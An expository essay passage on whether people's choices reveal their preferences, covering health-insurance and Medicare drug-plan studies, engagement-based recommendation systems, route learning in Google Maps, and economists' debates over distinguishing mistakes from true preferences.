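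The paperwork matters more than either adjustment. Someone who strongly dislikes it and expects eight hours of it would need about $1,110 to make up for the trouble. If the forecast is accurate, this is a real loss and much larger than the loss from risk. If the plan is no more trouble than the old one, the loss disappears once the person has joined. The choice was the same in both cases. (The firm did withdraw the generous plan in 2013, so it could have recorded the hours that people actually spent.)

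### Better fit and the remaining doubts

The survey answers clearly improved the fit. The likelihood-ratio statistic, twice the gain in log-likelihood, was 380 for eleven extra parameters. Handel and Kolstad counted each respondent from the generous plan several times to match the workforce, which may inflate the statistic, but probably not by enough to explain the improvement. They also call the survey measures "important predictors of choices" in the abstract of the published version (2015). The survey improved prediction and made the estimate of risk aversion more believable because it measured something new about the people choosing.

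Fit was a poorer guide to how much the misunderstandings mattered. Two other versions of the model replaced the separate questions about information with a single score for how much each employee knew. They fitted better still, with statistics of 596 and 708, and the average X hardly moved, at $931 and $918. But the average deterrent effect of poor information and expected paperwork on choosing the high-deductible plan rose from $1,787 to $3,057 and $2,598. When Handel and Kolstad kept the separate questions but dropped inertia, the effect was $3,356. Within this family of models, the estimate of risk aversion is therefore fairly robust, but the split between inertia and misunderstanding depends heavily on which version is used.

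A more serious doubt is whether ignorance caused the choice of plan. Someone determined to have full cover has little reason to learn the other plan's deductible. Their ignorance would then result from their caution, and the model would wrongly attribute their choice to ignorance. People may also have given survey answers that justified the plan they had already picked. Handel and Kolstad point out that new members of the high-deductible plan answered much like longer-standing ones, which suggests that people learn little from being in the plan. This doesn't rule out that cautious people never looked into it. The model assumes that caution and knowledge are unrelated among employees of the same age, sex and income. Handel and Kolstad acknowledge that if uninformed employees are more cautious, their own figures overstate the effect of misunderstanding.

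An employer could test this by telling a random half of its staff, before they choose, that both plans cover the same doctors. If many of the informed staff moved to the cheaper plan, caution could not fully explain their earlier choices.

### Forty drug plans and two models

The best-known dispute over such data concerns Medicare Part D, the American programme through which older people buy prescription-drug cover from private insurers. Abaluck and Gruber (2011), in *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, matched people's prescription claims to the plans on offer to them. A typical buyer in 2006 could choose from over 40 plans, and the difference in cost between the cheapest and the most expensive was about as large as the average cost.

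Abaluck and Gruber argue that a person who understands the plans should mind an extra dollar of premium as much as an extra dollar of expected spending at the pharmacy. They found that buyers gave premiums much more weight. Buyers also valued financial features of a plan beyond any effect on their own costs or risk, and put almost no value on reducing the variability of their costs.

Suppose plan A has a premium of $300 and expected pharmacy costs of $900, while plan B has a premium of $600 and expected pharmacy costs of $300. Plan B is $300 cheaper overall. A buyer who gives pharmacy costs only a fifth of the weight of premiums scores A at 300 + 180 = 480 and B at 600 + 60 = 660, and picks A. A is the right plan for this buyer if the low weight reflects a real preference, but if it is an oversight, the buyer has lost $300.

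Abaluck and Gruber treat it as an oversight. In their working paper, they call their method an "adjusted" revealed preference approach because it combines observed choices with restrictions on what people could reasonably want. They use it to calculate that buyers would probably have been better off choosing from only the three plans with the lowest average cost. The restrictions are an error model that is easy to defend for money but harder to defend for other features of a plan, such as the insurer's reputation for customer service, which a buyer may value and the data may not record.

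Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016) replied in a comment on the paper that a version of the same model without psychological biases could also explain the choices. They found that 79% of enrolment decisions from 2006 to 2010 were consistent with basic axioms of consumer theory. This result assumes full information, no cost of switching and no errors in the data, according to an earlier version of the comment.

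Passing such a test is weak evidence of a good choice, because a choice passes if any preference the test allows could have produced it. If the test allows people to care which insurer they have, someone who pays $300 extra for a familiar name passes, whether they value the name or never looked at the price. In their reply, Abaluck and Gruber (2016) call the tests "inherently conservative" at detecting mistakes. The 21% who failed did not necessarily all make mistakes either, since some may have had a good reason that the assumptions exclude, such as the trouble of switching.

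Both sides also appealed to prediction. Ketcham and colleagues reported that ruling out biases improved the model's forecasts of choices outside the data used to fit it. Abaluck and Gruber replied that their own model did better on comprehensive measures of fit and passed the checks their critics had proposed. Which model predicts better therefore depends partly on the measure used. Even a clear difference in predictive accuracy would not show whether buyers were making mistakes, because the unequal weights in a best-predicting model could still reflect tastes, and a model with equal weights could predict best even if some buyers were making expensive mistakes.

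Two of the three critics later moved some way towards their opponents' position. In *Evaluating Consumers' Choices of Medicare Part D Plans*, Keane, Ketcham and colleagues start from the view that in markets this complex it is "untenable to assume that choices fully reveal preferences". They let people differ both in what they want and in how they choose, and find that a mixture of three behavioural types, one of them "rational", describes the data well. This is more plausible than assuming that everyone shops carefully or that everyone has the same bias. But each buyer's type still has to be inferred from plan choices, so an adviser who wants to move the other two types to cheaper plans must assume that they are overlooking costs rather than paying for something they like.

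## Recommendation systems trained on what people do

Somebody scrolling through a social media site makes dozens of small choices in a few minutes. A *recommendation system* uses records of such choices to decide what to show next. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter's system in April 2023 ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Records of engagement show whether those predictions came true, but not whether users wanted to see the tweets.

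### The smart pantry

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a pantry that records what its owner eats and orders more of it. The manufacturer only wants owners to like the pantry enough to recommend it, so it has no motive to overfeed them. The pantry works very well for milk. But this owner can't resist Doritos, and had kept the habit in check by buying only a few small bags. Because the owner finishes every bag, the pantry orders larger bags and then more of them, and the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to. The pantry correctly predicts that the owner will eat whatever Doritos are on the shelf.

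Kleinberg and colleagues call this an *inversion problem*, in which the manufacturer has to work backwards from behaviour to a mental state, such as a preference. They compare this to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and the crew can convert that time into a distance only if they know the speed of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. At 1,500 metres per second, an echo after two seconds means an object 1,500 metres away. A computer could learn to predict the next echo from earlier ones without this physics. A longer record would improve the forecast but still not give a distance, which is why they write that "more data alone is not a solution".

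The comparison is too optimistic in one respect. Engineers can test sonar on an object at a known distance, but Kleinberg and colleagues accept in a footnote that we can't hope to measure true preferences. They use the term to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately.

Partial solutions can still be useful. As in the display-order example, people tend to click on search results near the top of the page even when a better answer is further down. Researchers measured this habit by tracking searchers' eyes, and search engines improved their rankings by allowing for it. The eye-tracking added evidence that the clicks didn't contain, and few people would argue that searchers value a result for its position.

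### How a longer session can be worth less

An earlier paper, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turns the pantry's problem into a formal model. A user sees one item after another, and two "selves" influence when the session ends. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q. The impulsive self responds to an item with probability p, and then the user goes straight on to the next one, whatever the reflective self wants. This gives

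Expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items that the reflective self wants. The second covers the extra items, which are worth nothing to that self and each subtract W. If the expected value is negative, the user stays away. The table shows some results for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Value to the user |
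|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |

If the platform replaces the original content with either of the next two versions, sessions lengthen from five items to six. One version makes the user better off and the other makes them worse off, but the platform can't tell which is which from session length. If the platform keeps making the content harder to stop, sessions grow to 7.5 items, at which point a visit is worth nothing to the user. If the content gets any harder to stop, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only p, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero value.

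Making content harder to stop isn't always bad, because it may also be better. Suppose v rises by 0.8p, so that the most compelling items are also the most valuable. Engagement is then a good guide to value only at first. The value of a visit climbs from 2.5 to 3.5 as sessions lengthen from five items to six, but falls to zero by the time they reach about eleven.

The model defines the user's real values as those of the reflective self. It also assumes that users are right on average about what a visit will be worth, so nobody keeps visiting a platform that makes them worse off overall. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which some people seemed happier after they stopped using social media. If those people had been misjudging what their visits were worth, the harm could be greater than this model allows.

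### Two rankings on Facebook

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested whether algorithms pick up more bias from quick choices than from slow ones. In the first experiment, 981 people chose four films from recommendations by strangers, whose randomly assigned names suggested their race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a fast-moving clock, and others had fifteen minutes. The rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, and the others were 1.4 points more likely. An algorithm trained on the rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, and one trained on the unrushed choices ranked them about one place higher.

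A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less support. Their preference for their own group was 0.5 points when they were rushed and 0.8 when they weren't, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. Yet the algorithm trained on the rushed choices again showed the larger gap, 3.3 places compared with 1.9. Agan and colleagues explain that algorithms average over similar choices and can turn a faint tendency into a consistent difference in rank. That doesn't explain why the gap was larger for the algorithm trained on rushed choices, since those choices showed no stronger tendency.

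They then audited two Facebook rankings. News Feed orders friends' posts, and users react to posts quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users said they think harder about whom to add. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and rated posts from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to"), while interviewers noted the apparent race of each poster. Among posts a user rated equally, News Feed ranked those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. In the friend suggestions, which 436 of the users also rated, the researchers detected no such gap and could rule out one larger than about 0.2 places. An audit of 200 users in India, which compared Hindus and Muslims, found a gap of 1.11 places in News Feed and no clear gap in the friend suggestions.

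A gap of 1.19 places among 60 posts was enough to put own-group posts from the bottom quarter of a user's ratings about level with other people's posts from the next quarter up. That such a small gap could do this suggests that News Feed's order followed users' ratings only loosely. For a subset of users, the researchers also recorded recent reactions and comments. Own-group posts made up 44.7% of the ten posts these users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten News Feed showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten they had interacted with. A system that predicts interactions would therefore tend to show them more own-group posts than they said they wanted. The ranking may have caused some of the extra interactions, since people can only react to posts they see.

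The comparison between the two rankings is weaker evidence about the effect of quick choices, because the rankings serve different purposes and the researchers asked different questions about them. Users said how much they wanted to see each post, but how familiar each suggested friend was. The second result therefore shows no racial gap among people whom the user knew equally well, though the user may not have wanted them equally as friends.

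This difference also matters for the worry that users rated posts by people of other races generously to look unprejudiced. Agan and colleagues reply that this should have distorted both audits, but users have little reason to be polite about how well they know somebody. Their better reply is that they didn't tell participants the study was about race, and none of the 50 they asked guessed that it was.

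### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological list of the latest tweets from the accounts a user follows. In February 2023, they collected ten tweets of each kind for 806 users and asked whether the users wanted to see tweets like these. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. But the users said they wanted its tweets only 0.06 standard deviations more than the chronological ones, and they wanted its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less. The engagement ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24).

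Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm doesn't cater to users' stated preferences. This is fair for political tweets but too strong for tweets in general, where the engagement ranking did slightly better than the alternative. More strikingly, a ranking can hold people's attention for longer than a chronological list even when they rate it hardly any better.

They also simulated a feed that kept the ten tweets each user had rated highest, out of roughly twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, but nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The result might have been different if the pool had contained more civil tweets by opponents, but the pool was small and half of it came from the engagement ranking.

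Ranking by stated preferences would thus have favoured people's own political side, but on Facebook it would have reduced the advantage of their own race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate, while other kinds of favouritism are more automatic. Alternatively, people may be more willing to admit political favouritism to a researcher. The ratings fit both explanations, which have different implications for what a feed should show.

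### Ranking by survey answers

Some companies now use survey answers to rank content. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a short-video system that learns from surveys as well as from likes and viewing time. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Meta asks users to answer "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale. Meta reports that engagement, retention and satisfaction all rose. If so, Meta may have been in the range where engagement and value increase together, as they do at first when compelling content is also better.

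Reports differ on how closely the recommendations now match users' interests. Social Media Today and Lakhani (2026), in *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement*, both give a starting point of 48.3%, but Social Media Today reports a rise to above 70% and Lakhani a rise to 63.2%. Both compare the recommendations with survey answers, so the result still measures prediction. The survey question also matters, because the pantry's owner could truthfully say that Doritos match their tastes very well and still not want another bag.

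In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose asking users whether they intend to come back for similar content. In the two-selves model, this is a better question because the reflective self decides whether to visit. But people can misjudge what they will do, and they may expect to return to something they would like to give up.

How researchers ask people what they want also seems to affect the result. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people who described what they wanted in an interview preferred the resulting feed to a baseline 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. For people who specified their feed by hand in a structured format, the figures were 33% and 28%, too close to show a preference. This is some evidence that people express wishes in interviews that they leave out of a form, although a direct comparison of the two kinds of feed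 would be stronger evidence.

Other trials use measures that are less closely tied to whether users are better off. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) showed 141 people pairs of feeds and asked which contained more content reflecting a value they held. People can recognise such a feed without wanting to use it every day. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia had 20 young adults design a news feed for an imaginary person. Participants rated their designs as more satisfying than a feed that maximised engagement, and the designs used more reliable news sources. But the researchers had selected people whose behaviour differed from their stated preferences, and people may choose worthier news for somebody else than they would enjoy themselves.

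Answering a survey is itself behaviour, with its own errors. Let u be how much a person wants to see something, c the estimate from their clicks and y their survey answer. If the clicks contain an error e₁ and the answer an error e₂, then

c − y = (u + e₁) − (u + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

Agan and colleagues suggest using a small survey to estimate this gap for each kind of content and then correcting the ranking of everything else. The correction works if e₂ is zero, an assumption they state. Suppose that, on a seven-point scale, a user's clicks imply a 6 for celebrity gossip and their survey answer is 3. The user may click more than they want to, or they may be embarrassed to admit how much they enjoy gossip. Repeating the survey would measure the gap of 3 more precisely but wouldn't show how much of it comes from each error.

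Agan and colleagues, like Kleinberg and colleagues, also suggest comparing quick behaviour, such as clicking, with slower behaviour, such as writing a comment, and extrapolating to a fully deliberate choice. The result depends on the assumed shape of the trend, as the first film experiment shows. The preference for one's own group was 3.1 points with five minutes to choose and 1.4 points with fifteen. If it falls by the same amount every minute, it reaches zero at about 23 minutes, but if it falls by the same *proportion*, it is still 0.6 points at 25 minutes and never quite reaches zero. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that data can't establish what happens outside the observed range, and they want psychologists to supply mathematical models that could.

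Surveys are still useful because the embarrassment that can distort their answers is a different source of error from the careless scrolling that can distort engagement data. If users engage less with some kind of post when they have more time, say they don't want it, and don't miss it after a month without it, there is a fairly strong case for showing them less of it.

### Routes that drivers took

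Google Maps is a better case for learning from behaviour alone. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the route model trained on 110 million trips. Google's researchers compared it with a rule that picks the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. They report improvements of 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as mopeds. Rawat and Rust describe these results as a 16–24% improvement in "global route quality".

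These figures are based on the share of trips on which the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. For cars worldwide, that share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, an increase of 6.8 percentage points, or about 16% of the starting figure. (The figure for two-wheelers comes from a smaller set of cities, so it isn't global.) The average overlap between recommended and actual routes rose from 69% to 72%. The training and test trips came from different dates, so this is a sound held-out test of prediction, but it doesn't directly show that the new routes were better for the people who drove them.

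There are still good reasons to think that many were. Drivers tell the app where they want to go, so it only has to infer how they like to get there. They find out quickly if a route is slow, and local drivers often know things that are missing from the map. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because it had a gate, though the gate was never closed. The old penalties sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The trained model gave the gated stretch a large positive reward, which cancelled the penalty. This reward misrepresents drivers' preferences, since they don't take the road for the sake of the gate, but it improves the recommendation by correcting an error in the map.

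The model will, however, learn errors that most drivers share, like the commuter's habit of turning towards the old office. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so some drivers may have taken a route because the app suggested it. The researchers accept that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users really prefer. Assigning the two kinds of route at random, then comparing travel times and asking drivers about their trips, would test the improvement more directly.

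### When the seller understands the mistakes

A good error model helps people only if whoever has it uses it for their benefit. Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi (2023), in *Steering Fallible Consumers*, study an intermediary that only wants to make sales. It offers a shopper one product, worth v to them net of its price. The shopper values it at v + m, where m is their mistake, and doesn't consider why the intermediary picked it. The intermediary offers something the shopper will really like if it has good information about v, but whatever the shopper overrates most if it has good information about m. For example, it might offer a credit card with complicated fees to somebody whose messages show that they don't understand such fees.

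The table gives the shopper's average gain per offer in three versions of the numerical example. Values and mistakes are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the shopper buys whenever the perceived value is positive. The last column assumes a huge range of products and perfect information about the shopper's mistakes.

| Average value of a product | Gain from a random offer | Gain when the seller knows the mistakes |
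|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.05 | −2 |
| 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 2 |

In the last column, the shopper buys practically everything, because the intermediary can always find a product that the shopper greatly overrates. The shopper's gain is therefore the average value of a product. The shopper loses badly if most products aren't worth buying. If most are worth buying, the pressure to buy helps slightly, because the shopper was wrongly turning some of them down. Heidhues and colleagues suggest life insurance as a possible example, since there is evidence that people of working age buy too little of it.

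A seller can exploit customers' mistakes without having a theory of them. Companies often run *A/B tests*, in which they show two versions of an advertisement or page to random groups of customers and keep the one that sells more. If the product is the same in both versions, the winner sells more because it changes how customers perceive the product. It may correct an underestimate of the product's value, but Heidhues and colleagues think that winning versions commonly make the product seem a better deal than it is, because firms profit from hiding part of the price. They argue for regulating such practices, and expect recommendations to do more good when based only on interests that customers have declared or products they have searched for themselves.

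## Deciding which deviations count as mistakes

A seller running A/B tests only needs to know which page sells more, but an assistant meant to help its user needs to know which of the user's choices to follow and which to correct. Some researchers think an assistant can't learn this from a record of choices without an explicit theory of mistakes. Others think an assistant can manage without one, or doubt that people have consistent preferences to uncover.

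### Christiano's argument

Christiano starts from a deliberately easy version of the problem. Imagine unlimited computing power and a table showing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thinks that even this problem remains wide open. His argument has four premises:

1. A perfectly accurate model of a person, used to act for that person, only does what the person would have done.
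2. Many important tasks will require better decisions than the best human experts make.
3. To decide better than the person, a machine needs an account of which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes.
4. Predictive accuracy does not show which account is right.

If all four are true, the account of mistakes has to come from something other than accuracy.

A perfect model could let a machine do more than imitate the person, because the imagined table also covers situations the person will never be in, such as having a month to study a question with good advisers. The machine could do today what the person would decide after that month, which might be much better than imitation. But trusting that decision over a hasty one already assumes that haste causes mistakes.

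A machine that copies a person's most common choice can also outperform the person. Suppose a doctor picks the right treatment for a condition 70% of the time and errs at random. A machine that always picks the doctor's most common treatment for that condition is right every time. The same rule would take the commuter who has changed jobs to the old office every day. The rule fails when mistakes come from habit, so anyone who uses it is relying on an error model in which errors are random.

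Many tasks call for better decisions than experts make, but not all of them require a machine to infer goals from behaviour. Chess programs beat every human player without a model of human mistakes because the rules define winning. Christiano's argument applies to tasks with no such definition of success, as in his example of setting good policies.

An account of mistakes also does not have to cover every mistake a person makes. Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is any easier than describing human behaviour completely, and he may be right if the description must cover all of a person's mistakes. But a bank can stop a customer from sending money to a mistyped account number without knowing anything about the customer's other errors.

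Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports the claim that accuracy gives no guidance to an observer who makes no normative assumptions. Even one modest assumption about what people want can sometimes let the observer learn much more.

### Bets that reveal a mistake

Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) illustrate this in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* with a woman who bets on a fair coin. The table shows which bets she takes after seeing different flips.

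| What she has just seen | She takes | She turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads | $85 on heads, $120 on tails | $120 on heads, $90 on tails |
| Three tails | $120 on heads, $85 on tails | $90 on heads, $120 on tails |
| No flips | A bet paying $120 or $90 | A bet paying $120 or $85 |

After a streak, she takes a bet worth $102.50 on average and turns down one worth $105. If she cares only about the average payout, she must think the side that hasn't come up recently has a more than 54% chance. This is the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that after several heads, tails is "due".

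The inference requires assuming that she wants more money and that how much she likes it doesn't depend on how a coin lands. Few people would dispute that. Whether the coin is fair is a matter of fact, so anyone who accepts the assumption has to conclude that her belief is wrong.

She also bets on fruit. After three heads, she prefers 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. After three tails, she again takes the smaller bet, this time with the oranges on heads. When she has seen no flips, she takes the bets with 5 pieces of fruit. Both bets give an even chance of apples or oranges, so an analyst who assumes she understands coins would have to conclude that streaks make her want less fruit. But if she believes that tails is due after three heads, she is giving up a piece of fruit for a better chance of oranges, so she must like oranges more than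 apples.

Her choices show that she prefers oranges, but they don't get her oranges any more often, and she ends up with less fruit. An assistant that imitated her would keep taking the smaller bets, while one that understood the fallacy would take the larger ones and would bring her oranges when it could simply choose.

The fallacy also affects which opportunities are good for her. Suppose that after three heads on coin A, she could have either the same money bets on that coin or those bets on a new coin B with the lower payouts reduced by a dollar. On coin A she takes the bet worth $102.50, but on coin B she takes one worth $104.50. She is better off with coin B, although she might well choose coin A if asked.

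Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, suggest using the method on small investors who lose much of their return to trading costs. Such investors may enjoy trading or think they can pick winners. If they also bet that the shares they buy will beat other shares, and they lose those bets, the case for a mistake is strong. One complication is that people with money in the market may bet on a crash because they would need the money more if it happened.

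Bets can also reveal mistaken beliefs about oneself. Suppose somebody will later choose between candy and an apple, and can now attach a one-cent bonus to either. If they attach it to the apple and then eat the candy, they lose the cent, which suggests that they overestimated their self-control. This works if their choice is predictable and a cent is too little to change it. If their choice varies from day to day, they may have attached the bonus to encourage themselves to eat the apple, and Kőszegi and Rabin admit they haven't found a way to measure beliefs in such cases.

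Even when someone has clearly made a mistake, it may be unclear which of their choices to follow. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without an anaesthetic and expects to keep to the plan, but asks for one during labour. She was wrong about what she would do. If she underestimated the pain, her later choice is the better guide. If she had good reasons for the plan but lacked the self-control to follow it, her earlier choice is the better one to follow. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that researchers can look for other behaviour that the two explanations predict differently. For example, if women who had already been through labour usually planned to have an anaesthetic, this would favour the explanation that she underestimated the pain, though it wouldn't settle what any one woman wants.

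### What no choice can confirm

An economist might hope to avoid such assumptions by supposing that people never make mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, prove that this isn't enough. Let h(x | X) be how happy a person is with option x when the menu is X, and let c(X) be the option they choose. The person's well-being when facing menu X is then

H(X) = h(c(X) | X)

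Kőszegi and Rabin allow any amount of choice data and assume that the person always picks the option with the highest h. They prove that for any menu Z, some happiness function fits all the choices and makes the person happier with Z than with any other menu. Adding the same large number to the happiness of every option on Z changes no choices, because the best option on Z is still the best, but it can raise H(Z) as high as the analyst likes. Reward shaping leaves a similar ambiguity, with one unknown number for each situation.

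For example, a dieter's happiness might be 3 when eating an apple with no candy available, 2 when eating candy with both available, and 1 when eating an apple with both available. The dieter takes the candy whenever it is there, but would be happier without the option. Letting the dieter choose between a menu with candy and one without may not reveal this, because someone who feels humiliated by locking the candy away might never do it, but still be glad if somebody else did.

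This possibility matters for any system that decides what to show people. Kőszegi and Rabin also apply it to experiments on fairness, in which most people would rather receive $11 while a stranger gets $25 than have both receive $10. These people may still dislike coming out behind, and be happier if the experimenter gave both people $10, but choose the $11 because they would feel worse about taking $15 from the stranger.

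Kőszegi and Rabin don't think this undermines most of economics. The usual assumption, that the menu itself doesn't affect well-being, is often good enough. But it is still an assumption about psychology that choices can't confirm, so economists who reject theories of mistakes for that reason face the same objection.

The theorem also lets defenders of rationality copy any theory of mistakes. They can say that the woman with the coins enjoys betting on tails after three heads and on heads after three tails. This odd taste would explain every bet, and with suitable assumptions about her happiness it would also reproduce the conclusion that she is better off with coin B. Kőszegi and Rabin prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it predicts what she will do with new bets, whereas defenders have to tailor the odd taste to bets she has already made.

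This is a good reason, and it shows that Christiano's claim about accuracy is too strong. Correctly predicting new *kinds* of choice can favour one account of mistakes over another, once everyone agrees on something like the value of money. It helps less when both accounts are psychologically plausible. For example, a dieter who never locks the candy away may dislike restricting themselves or may wrongly expect to resist it. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that simple choices can't distinguish these explanations.

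### Ranking only what people choose consistently

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid asking what lies behind a choice. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the menu and d is an *ancillary condition*, a circumstance such as the order of a list or the time of day that may affect the choice but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to welfare. C(X, d) contains the options that the person is willing to choose in that situation, and G is the set of situations from which the analyst takes guidance. Option x is *unambiguously chosen* over y, written x P\* y, if

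y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y

The statement x P\* y means that the person never chooses y when x is available. This ranking can't contain a cycle. Suppose that A P\* B, B P\* C and C P\* A, and that the menu consists of A, B and C. The presence of A rules out B, B rules out C, and C rules out A, so the person couldn't choose any of them. Bernheim and Rangel exclude this case by assuming that people always choose something and that G includes every finite menu under at least one condition.

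They also prove that P\* is the most informative ranking that never contradicts a choice. If the person picks an option from a menu in any situation in G, P\* never ranks another option on that menu above it. Any other ranking with this property leaves at least as many pairs unranked.

Because of this caution, P\* often gives no ranking. A person who always takes the top option on a screen chooses A or B depending on which is listed first, so P\* doesn't rank the two. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had been given a mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. If one person gave both answers, P\* would imply only that the mug was worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to them, so an assistant couldn't use it to decide whether to accept $5 for the mug. Random choice is a bigger problem. Under the softmax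 rule, people sometimes choose each option on every menu, so P\*, applied literally, would rank nothing.

Removing situations from G leaves fewer conflicts and so allows more rankings. Bernheim's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016) proposes a standard for deciding which situations to remove. Many economists define a mistake as a choice that conflicts with true preferences, and then infer true preferences from choices that aren't mistakes. To avoid this circularity, Bernheim calls a choice a mistake if the person misread the options or their consequences, given the information available to them, and would choose another available option in a situation where they read the options and consequences correctly.

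In his example, Norma has looked into a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears, but later misremembers and takes the yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. If she would take the red box after looking again, her choice was a mistake. An analyst can detect the mistake by asking her what the boxes contain before she chooses. It isn't enough for her to say afterwards that she wishes she had taken the red box, because she may have changed her mind.

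This standard is practical because it requires limited knowledge. The analyst has to know that Norma misremembered, but doesn't need to know that she expected bananas or have a complete theory of her memory. Eye-tracking might show that the person at the screen made some choices without reading the lower option. The analyst could then discard those choices and rely on ones made after reading both. If the person reads both and still takes whichever is on top, the conflict remains.

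Analysts still have to use judgement when applying Bernheim's standard. If they call the order of the list an ancillary condition, they assume that the person doesn't value taking the first option they see. Bernheim recommends assuming that people care about the circumstances of choosing only as far as these affect what they get, because their choices would otherwise give little guidance to anyone choosing for them. That makes the method usable, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may disagree about which conditions are ancillary, and argue that their framework at least shows where the disagreement lies.

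Cases between fact and taste are harder to classify. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that drugs make part of the brain exaggerate the link between a cue, such as the sight of a cigarette, and the reward that follows. They therefore treat choices made in the presence of such cues as based on a misreading, which would justify discarding some of the choices of Bob, the long-term smoker. The biology supports this better than a general dislike of smoking would, but an exaggerated craving is less clearly an error than a wrong belief about what is in a box.

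### Modelling how people choose

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue for methods that start from an explicit model of how people choose, rather than methods that use no model of the person. In one of their own models, from *Categorize then choose*, people sort the options into categories before choosing. The model allows some inconsistent choices but rules out certain patterns of reversal, so data could show that it is wrong.

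Such a model could help an analyst rank options that P\* leaves unranked. Suppose a diner picks pasta over salad, but picks salad when the menu also includes pizza. P\* doesn't rank pasta and salad because the diner has chosen each while the other was available. In the model, the diner switches because they group pizza with pasta as "heavy food" and reject the whole group. An analyst who thinks this grouping distorts the diner's judgement can then rank pasta above salad.

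But another analyst could accept the same model and think that the pizza reminded the diner of a sensible resolution to eat less, which would make the salad the better guide. Bernheim makes the same objection with a model in which people choose the option with the highest s among those whose u is above some threshold. One economist says that u measures how good an option is and s measures how eye-catching it is. A second says the reverse, and a third says that people care about both. All three make the same predictions but disagree about what is good for the person.

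Manzini and Mariotti are right that a stated model is easier to criticise than an unstated one, and a good model can help an analyst decide which circumstances to investigate. But testing the model's predictions doesn't test whether it is right to label a deviation a mistake. Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral incentive compatibility and empirically informed welfare analysis*, describes a growing practice of modelling welfare separately from the forces that lead people to unwise decisions. Those forces can include false beliefs, which researchers can check against facts, and preferences that researchers *judge* irrelevant to welfare.

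### Whether there is a consistent preference to find

The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to inferring what people really want by removing their errors. In their view, this means treating a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Although psychologists have explained many of the faults, nobody has explained how the supposed inner agent arrives at consistent preferences.

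They imagine Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is nearer the front. They then suppose he has perfect attention, memory and self-control, and all the relevant information. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him, but these facts may still not determine which is better for him, all things considered. If they don't, he may go on taking whichever is in front, and it is hard to say what error of reasoning he would be making. So correcting all of a person's errors doesn't necessarily leave them with consistent preferences.

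One reply is that if position can tip the choice, the two options must be about equally good, so it hardly matters which one Joe gets. This is plausible for lunch but less so for careers. A person may be unable to rank two careers and still be unmoved by a slightly higher salary in one. In that case neither career is clearly better, but they aren't equal either, and the choice matters a great deal.

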